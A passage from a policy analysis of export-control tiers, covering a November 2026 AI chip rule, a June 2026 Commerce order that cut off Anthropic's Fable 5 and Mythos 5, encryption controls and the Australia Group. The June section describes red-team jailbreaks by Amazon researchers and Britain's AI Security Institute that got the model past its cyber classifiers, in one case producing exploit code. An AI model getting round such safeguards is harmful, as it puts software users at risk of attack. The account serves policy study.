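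Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil appear to have been much quieter. Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary are based elsewhere, and none of the three countries faced an investigation as prominent as Singapore's.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed gaps China had been exploiting for years.

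### From ranking countries to naming risks

The Diffusion Rule started from a licence requirement for every destination. Under the November rule, most countries need no licence for AI chips, and only those on a list of concerns do. Besides the five new names, the requirement covers older groups of countries that raise national security or missile concerns, such as Saudi Arabia. Poland is on none of these lists, so for chips it is now treated the same as Germany.

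This spares the United States a quarrel with most of its allies, because unlisted governments have nothing to protest. It also lets licensing officers concentrate on fewer shipments. The drawback is that officials list a country only after they have reason to worry about it. A smuggler who loses the route through Malaysia can look for a country that is not yet listed, and the Secretary of Commerce can add that country only after somebody notices.

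For customers who rent computing power, a parent company headquartered in China now triggers the control wherever the data centre is. This closes a gap that no list of destinations could, but it relies on the data centre finding out who really owns its customer. A Chinese developer that rents through an intermediary with no visible Chinese owner may pass the check, much as Imhausen's Hong Kong factory hid from suppliers that their goods were going to Libya.

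Buyers in the five named countries qualify for the exemption by having an American headquarters. The Diffusion Rule had given British, German and Japanese companies much the same access as American ones. Now a German cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence, while an American competitor there does not. BIS can punish an American parent more easily, which is a reason to treat it differently. But an American headquarters is weak evidence of honesty, since the man arrested in October ran a company in California.

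BIS has also changed the incentives it gives other governments. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-group country could have doubled its limit by giving Washington security assurances. Under the November rule, a country that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions, new licence requirements or "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Singapore prosecutes evasion as fraud but declines to enforce the American rules themselves. Washington alone will decide whether this counts as tolerating evasion.

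## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, five months before the November chip rule, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models developed by Anthropic. The department had never before enforced a control on the use of a model. Anthropic sold access through an API and kept the weights, so no customer held a copy of either model. It had already sorted its customers into trust tiers, which the order overrode for eighteen days.

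### Anthropic's own tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that got initial access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The aim was for them to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model as good. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

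On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose partners by how much harm they could prevent and how well they would protect their access, and it did not list nationality as a criterion.

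The European Union wanted access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports an agreement in early June, about two months after the first American partners gained access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access within days, but on 1 July a European Commission spokesman was still talking about discussions to gain it, so ENISA may never have used the model.

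Britain had a different kind of access through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's next model before release. In a brief first round, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests.

That next model came out on 9 June as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. An older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. This happened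 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers.

The boundary between the public tier and the trusted tier was therefore a filter on the provider's servers. Anyone who got past the filter would get part of the trusted tier's access without applying for it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national anywhere use either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it went ahead without one. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose, so it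 applied to a French engineer in Ohio on a work visa but not to one with a green card.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to switch off both models for all customers, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The address check that American websites used for encryption downloads in the 1990s would not have been enough, because a computer's address suggests its location but not the user's citizenship.

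On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies.

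A French engineer at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not, even if Anthropic had already vetted it for Glasswing. American officials had worried that some of the partners Anthropic admitted were too closely linked to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. This may explain some of their caution, but doubts about one partner are a poor reason to exclude every foreign one.

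Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining diversion risks. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, under the letter | American citizens and permanent residents | American partners, without their foreign staff |
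| 12 June, in practice | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 listed American institutions, with their foreign staff |
| 1 July | General public | The same institutions, with others to follow after talks with the government |

After the withdrawal, Anthropic still did not have full control over who could use Mythos. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to admit the other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign. The licence requirement no longer applied, so the foreign partners were waiting for an informal agreement that no published rule required.

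### Two accounts of the danger

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, so the fullest early account of the government's view came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose remarks Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the technique made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

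Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, discussed the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

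Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On 12 June it said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the flaws in question were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks it ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

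Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the more useful evidence because it bears on foreign availability. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denies them little. But the comparison covers only the results Amazon's researchers got from the model, and a more persistent attacker might have got further with a similar method.

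CAISI's role is harder to reconcile with the order. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the body Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness was the justification for the emergency order, though it may have reached that view only after 12 June.

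Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel it. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, so officials were by then worried about more than one company. Still, OpenAI received only a request, not an order with criminal penalties like Anthropic's.

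Anthropic secured the return of Fable 5 mainly through commitments. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

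- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

The first criterion is close to the old question of foreign availability. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something. BIS can send one without first consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

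Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a catch-all military intelligence control, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this ground some factual basis. But Lutnick applied the control to all countries, so even a hospital in Leeds needed a licence. He did not say what military intelligence use he had in mind.

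The second ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging" technology essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans from the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires. Kessler told the House committee that the BIS letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. BIS normally handles "is informed" letters this way, but that does not answer the question about the emerging technology section.

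Both grounds also assume that using a model is an export. Suppose a Canadian lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a lease. American law might treat three things in that exchange as exported.

The weights are the clearest candidate, but they stayed with the provider and never reached the lawyer. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including people the company needed to fix the problem. The only list entry written for weights, 4E091, was outdated, and BIS did not enforce it.

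A model's reply might also count as the controlled export. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover some model output, such as instructions for building controlled hacking tools. It plainly does not cover a summary of a lease. The letter also required a licence for the models themselves rather than for particular kinds of answer, and Lutnick did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

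The order restricted access to the models, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why treating access as an export is a stretch. Inside the United States, the deemed export rule depends on a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees only answers, not the weights or the design. The letter also went against BIS's published opinions on the remote use of software, the last of which dates from 2014.

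The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which developers copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers did this to its models. If enough answers add up to a copy, giving access to a model might amount to releasing it slowly. But the deemed export rule already excludes a similar case. It doesn't cover object code, the translated version of source code that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. And even if distillation justifies a control on customers who send questions in bulk, it doesn't justify one on a lawyer asking about a lease.

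Anthropic had a possible defence in the exemption for published software, because so many people were using Fable 5. That defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not really published it to them.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for the judge to strike down. No court appears to have ruled on whether API access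 is an export.

Congress had been working on the same gap. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the act in January by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting American chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still described it as a bill on 25 June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer that the House thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency may already have.

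BIS has since stepped back from the theory behind the June letter. If officials had believed it, they could have used it in the November rule on rented chips, but they controlled the hardware instead.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to control models. BIS's control list has a temporary category for newly sensitive items. BIS could publish technical thresholds there, so that every developer would know what kind of model concerned the government.

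### What allies said and what they did

Many European politicians responded to the shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a wake-up call, and Gabriel Attal, another candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

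Few of these people could act on what they said. One who could was Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI. He concluded that national security had become a question of AI capability. On 1 July Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In the meantime the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, from another American company, OpenAI.

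Some of the investments and deals that commentators linked to the shutdown were under way before it. On 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, the Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package, which aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI. The Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Four days after the order, Fortune reported that Mistral, the French developer that many politicians named as Europe's alternative, was in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Those talks had almost certainly begun before the order. The merger of the Canadian developer Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha also came too early to be a response.

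Two European security agencies did change suppliers. The German Marshall Fund reports that France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and that Germany's equivalent agency had also changed vendors. These decisions were in keeping with European sentiment at the time, but agencies take longer than a fortnight to choose such systems, and Palantir's data-analysis software is a different product from Fable or Mythos. The clearest policy to follow was the Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which is meant to improve Europe's ability to evaluate advanced models and to create regular channels for secure access to them.

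In the last full week of June, while Fable 5 was still off, the EU and several European governments moved closer to Washington by signing up to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition. A.J. Bhadelia, a Cohere executive, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". The United Arab Emirates, already a signatory, wanted a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

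Most European users lost little, which helps explain the mild response. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that the controls would probably not last, that GPT-5.5 was comparable and still on sale, and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on the leading American models. Cyberdefence was the main exception. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

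Around the same time, G7 leaders met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over lunch at their summit in France. The executives called for an American-led coalition to agree rules for advanced AI, including who gets access to the strongest models. There was also talk of a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries. Chatham House expects such a scheme to deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. It also argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared crisis.

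### The framework after June

On 2 June, before Lutnick sent his letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for advanced models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Chatham House reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days and that lobbying shortened the period.

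OpenAI was the first to go through something similar. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step towards wider availability. The effect was much like that of the list in Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, sent the same day. But OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no order to challenge in court.

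How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has ways to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who stay outside the scheme now know this. The June letter, whatever its legal weaknesses, had become the threat behind the voluntary scheme. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

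An August deadline for part of the new system passed, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of a report in the *Telegraph*. According to that report, the administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but had reversed the decision by 11 October. The account rests on one newspaper, and the White House and the companies did not immediately comment. If the report is right, Washington had for a time turned away testers who had already helped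 to probe Fable 5's safeguards, with no obvious gain to American security. Since the request and the reversal were both informal, officials could change their minds again without announcing it.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Anthropic had asked for part of this just before the June order, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

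On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one called Specialized Access. Security teams apply for a level according to their work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, share one underlying model, as their predecessors did. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. While the framework remains secret, an applicant in Warsaw or Seoul cannot know whether American officials also help decide on the application.

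## Why some tiers held and others did not

The Australia Group has coordinated export controls for 41 years. The United States dropped most of its encryption tiers after about three years and withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. The table compares these cases with key recovery, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the November 2026 chip rule.

| Case | Who sorted | Criterion | What trusted states gained | Foreign availability | Could officials see misuse? | Outcome |
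|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group, from 1985 | Members, by consensus | Working export controls and both weapons treaties | Shared intelligence; fewer licences where national law allows | Partial; high for common chemicals | Sometimes, often years later | Still running, with leaks |
| Key recovery, 1996–2000 | United States, seeking allies' agreement | Whether police could get the keys | Strong American products, as for most other buyers | High | Rarely | Allies refused it |
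| Encryption tiers, 1996–2000 | United States | Key length, buyer's industry, laws against money laundering | Strong products for banks and some other buyers | High | Rarely | Mostly lifted |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | United States | Officials' unpublished assessments | Chips without a national limit; securely stored weights | Low for the best chips | Partly for chips, hardly for copied weights | Withdrawn |
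| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | United States | Nationality, then a list of American institutions | Nothing | High, by Anthropic's account | Partly, since the models stayed on the provider's servers | Lifted after 18 days |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | United States | Diversion risk and location of headquarters | Chips without a licence | Low for the best chips | Partly | In force since 19 November |

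The ability to monitor use had little to do with how long a tier lasted. The order on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, even though Anthropic could screen every request to it. The Australia Group still operates, although its members often learned of a diversion long after the goods had arrived.

### When refusing a sale pays

Exporters often defend a doubtful sale by saying that someone else would have made it anyway. A simple model shows when that is a good reason. Suppose a supplier gains g from a sale and suffers harm h if the buyer is armed. If the supplier refuses, there is a chance q that someone else sells. Selling is worth g − h, and refusing is worth −qh, because the harm may come regardless. Refusing is therefore better only if:

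(1 − q)h > g

A supplier that refuses a sale always loses the gain, but it prevents the harm only if nobody else would have sold. With harm h = 10 and gain g = 2, refusing is the better choice when q, the probability that someone else would sell, is below 0.8.

The chance q depends heavily on the number of suppliers. If each of n others independently sells with probability p, the chance that at least one of them sells is q = 1 − (1 − p)^n. A member state of the Australia Group has 41 fellow members, while a member of CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, had 16 by 1989. The table keeps h = 10 and g = 2.

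| Other suppliers | q if each has a 1% chance of selling | q if each has a 4% chance | Chance per supplier at which refusal stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 55% |
| 16 | 15% | 48% | 10% |
| 41 | 34% | 81% | 3.8% |

With 41 other suppliers, a small lapse by each is enough to make one country's refusal pointless. This doesn't justify a smaller group, because a country that can make fermenters can sell them whether or not it is a member, and joining ought to make it less likely to sell to the wrong buyer.

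Real suppliers do not decide independently. When Germany reports a refusal, every other member hears of it, which can lower p for all of them at once. News of sales can have the opposite effect. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) recounts how Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it build quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviets down, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. In the model's terms, Toshiba had been acting as if q were low and learned that it was close to 1. The French government later excused its firms' sales partly on the ground that CoCom "did not work very well".

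Another simplification in the model is that all suppliers' items are equivalent. If a rival's item is worse or arrives later, its sale does less harm, so refusal is worth more. Delay was much of what CoCom could hope for. In 1978 the official who had run the Pentagon's export controls estimated that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

This calculation leaves out reputation and retaliation. A government that undercuts its partners may damage its reputation and get less intelligence from them, a loss of c. A refused buyer may punish the supplier, a loss of r. Refusal is then the better choice if (1 − q)h + c > g + r. With h and g as before and q at 0.9, the supplier will refuse only if c exceeds r by more than 1.

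China can retaliate strongly. Lind and Mastanduno point to its control of minerals such as gallium and germanium, which it has repeatedly withheld in response to American export controls. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes China using its control of supply to punish Japan over statements about Taiwan. Retaliation for American decisions can also hurt allies. In October 2025 China restricted chips from Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer, which severely disrupted Europe's car industry. Tan (2026) thinks this was probably a response to a change in American export policy (*The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*).

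A powerful country can deliberately raise c by threatening sellers. Economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have studied when it should threaten foreign firms and when it should threaten their governments.

Suppliers also disagree about h, so two governments can reason the same way about the same machine and reach opposite decisions. If Washington puts the harm from a sale to China at 10, The Hague puts it at 3, and g is 2, the Dutch will refuse only if q is below a third. Lind and Mastanduno note that the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about antagonising it.

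### Three kinds of defection

Most of the harm from a nerve-gas plant falls on people other than the company that supplied it. A company that gains 2 from the sale and bears only 1 of the harm will sell even if q is zero, though its government, counting the full harm of 10, would refuse. The result is **covert sales by firms**, which evade a rule their government still supports. A 10 per cent chance of a penalty worth 20 would deter this company, but before 1990 the Australia Group's members had hardly prosecuted anyone.

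The Australia Group's best-known failures were mostly of this kind, and so is the alleged smuggling behind the November 2026 rule. Britain's 2012 licences for Syria were different because officials knew of the sale and approved it.

Covert sales are the easiest defection for governments to tackle together, since both sides want to catch the same people. Singapore's response to the November rule fits this pattern. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country could help the United States check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Checks would raise the chance of catching a smuggler without requiring Singapore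 to enforce American law.

Some governments **openly refuse to follow a rule they never agreed to**. They break no promise, though officials in Washington may see little difference. Key recovery is the clearest example. The undercutting model fits it poorly, because the European Commission and several allies thought the spare keys would themselves do harm, and so were not weighing a profit against a harm they acknowledged.

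CoCom's allies did something similar in the early 1980s. Europe was pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviets when, after Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union to companies in Europe. Margaret Thatcher said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts. Threatening penalties works on smugglers, but here it turned a trade dispute into a quarrel between allies.

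The AI Diffusion Rule also belongs here, because Poland, the Baltic states and the European Commission objected to a ranking they had no part in drawing up. But Washington withdrew the rule before any of them had to decide whether to obey it, so the case is weaker evidence.

The other possibility is building a substitute, and here the refused customer often matters more than a rival supplier. The model takes q as given, but a refusal today can raise q for every later sale by creating a market for someone else. American encryption controls created such a market for the German firm Brokat. Lind and Mastanduno describe a later case in which foreign manufacturers designed satellites without American parts to escape American licensing. The American share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

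The June 2026 order also belongs under substitution, though the evidence is mostly statements by European politicians. The time needed to develop a substitute matters a great deal. A small company could write a good encryption program in the 1990s, whereas a factory for advanced chips takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build. The Diffusion Rule did not last long enough to show whether its middle group would have paid for alternatives.

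### Testing four explanations

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the United States and its allies cooperated in CoCom between 1949 and 1990. In a 2025 article, he and Lind compare CoCom with today's controls on China. They find that CoCom's members had a common enemy, traded little with it, met regularly under settled rules, and held most of the advanced technology between them. These conditions come close to the four explanations most often given for why tiers hold: a shared view of the threat, low commercial cost, a say in the rules, and low foreign availability.

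Even with all four, CoCom failed to keep a lot of sensitive technology from the Soviet Union. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviets had acquired about 75 per cent of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services. The explanations therefore concern whether governments stay in a system, which is easier to achieve than making the system work.

A comparison of two regimes gives good support to the idea that **a shared view of the threat** helps a tier hold. The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have much the same voting and licensing rules. Of the two, Russia belongs only to Wassenaar, where, according to Lind and Mastanduno, it has obstructed updates to the control lists and used shared information to gather intelligence. Brockmann finds that the three regimes other than the Australia Group have become increasingly bogged down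 since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Australia Group has continued to revise its lists. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups cover different goods, but it does hold the voting rules constant.

Governments that agreed about a threat did not always agree about the remedy. France and Britain shared the American worry about criminals using encryption but still gave up key escrow. CoCom's members had the same trouble whenever the embargo list grew. They cooperated reasonably well on a narrow embargo in the 1960s, but by the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

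That example is also about **foreign availability**, which explains the encryption case well but the Diffusion Rule badly. The rule collapsed sooner than the encryption tiers had, even though chips are about as favourable a case as an exporting government could have. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease, who says that virtually no chip can be made anywhere without some American tools or design software. American rules therefore reach many foreign-made chips, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of that power when it repealed the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

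American control of chips has limits because other countries also hold key points in the supply chain. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among them. But none of these countries had used that position to break the Diffusion Rule. A control is worth having when the product is hard to get elsewhere, but that does not make anyone want to keep it.

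The Australia Group has survived even though some of the items it controls are fairly widely available. Many countries can make sodium fluoride, for example, but a member that refuses to sell a drum of it gives up very little, so g is small and refusal can be worthwhile even when q is high.

Poland is the most useful test of whether a say in the rules makes a country accept its tier. It belongs to the Australia Group, takes part in its decisions and applies its lists, but it protested loudly when BIS ranked it below Ireland for AI chips. Its view of the threat can hardly have differed between the two regimes. Commercial loss is also an unlikely reason, because the chip limit was well above what Poland's foreign minister said it needed. Poland seems to have objected to being sorted by somebody else.

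But a vote does not guarantee compliance. Canada and Germany accepted Wassenaar's 64-bit ceiling as a compromise they did not much want, then promptly used their licensing to get around it.

CoCom's decisions bound every member at the same moment, a procedural advantage that the current controls lack. American officials now negotiate with one government at a time. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used the gap between American and allied announcements to stockpile chips, chemicals and chip-making machines.

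Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition, does not give its members a vote. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) quotes an August draft of an American letter to signatories, which describes joining as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration that calls supply chain security a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That report appeared on the day BIS filed the rule naming Singapore, another member of the coalition. Teo said the next day that Singapore was talking to Washington about the rule's scope. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that American policy in practice presses allies to adopt American AI systems more than it seeks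 real cooperation on innovation or enforcement.

**Commercial cost** is the factor that has changed most since the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom countries' total trade, whereas Lind and Mastanduno describe China as the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 2023 the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, although some officials and executives in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation and lost sales. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants the cooperation to last. Brockmann found a similar complaint across the four regimes in 2019. Members believed that controls hurt some industries more than others, and this was hampering common standards.

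The United States has already weakened the controls in exchange for cooperation. The Biden administration gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to supply their own factories in China with equipment that other firms could not send there.

American companies bore much of the cost of the encryption controls and the Diffusion Rule, and they could lobby the government that had written the rules. They did so for years against the encryption controls and for four months against the Diffusion Rule. The Australia Group has never faced similar opposition. BIS was already approving exports of listed pathogens to member countries before it dropped the licence requirement, so the requirement had inconvenienced laboratories more than it had reduced sales.

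Much of the allies' anger, especially in Warsaw, seems to have come from having no say. The cost to American industry seems a stronger reason for Washington's withdrawals, although in May 2025 officials also cited the damage to relations with dozens of countries.

Three regimes are too few to establish why some tiers held and others did not. The Australia Group does well on a shared threat, a say in the rules and low cost, while the American encryption tiers did badly on all three, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered. The Diffusion Rule had only low foreign availability in its favour, which shows that low availability alone cannot sustain a tier but does not help rank the other factors. Nobody knows whether the 18 trusted countries would have kept to the Diffusion Rule, because they never had to.

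CoCom is a fourth case, and people who know it well draw opposite lessons from it. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have called for a successor, encouraged by how allies coordinated controls on Russia after 2022. Lind and Mastanduno think a formal body aimed at China would be a mistake because it would make governments choose sides in public. Some, perhaps South Korea, would decline to join, and Washington would be back to threatening its allies. Their view seems more persuasive for chips, where members would have a lot of trade with China to lose, than for pathogens, where a formal group already works.

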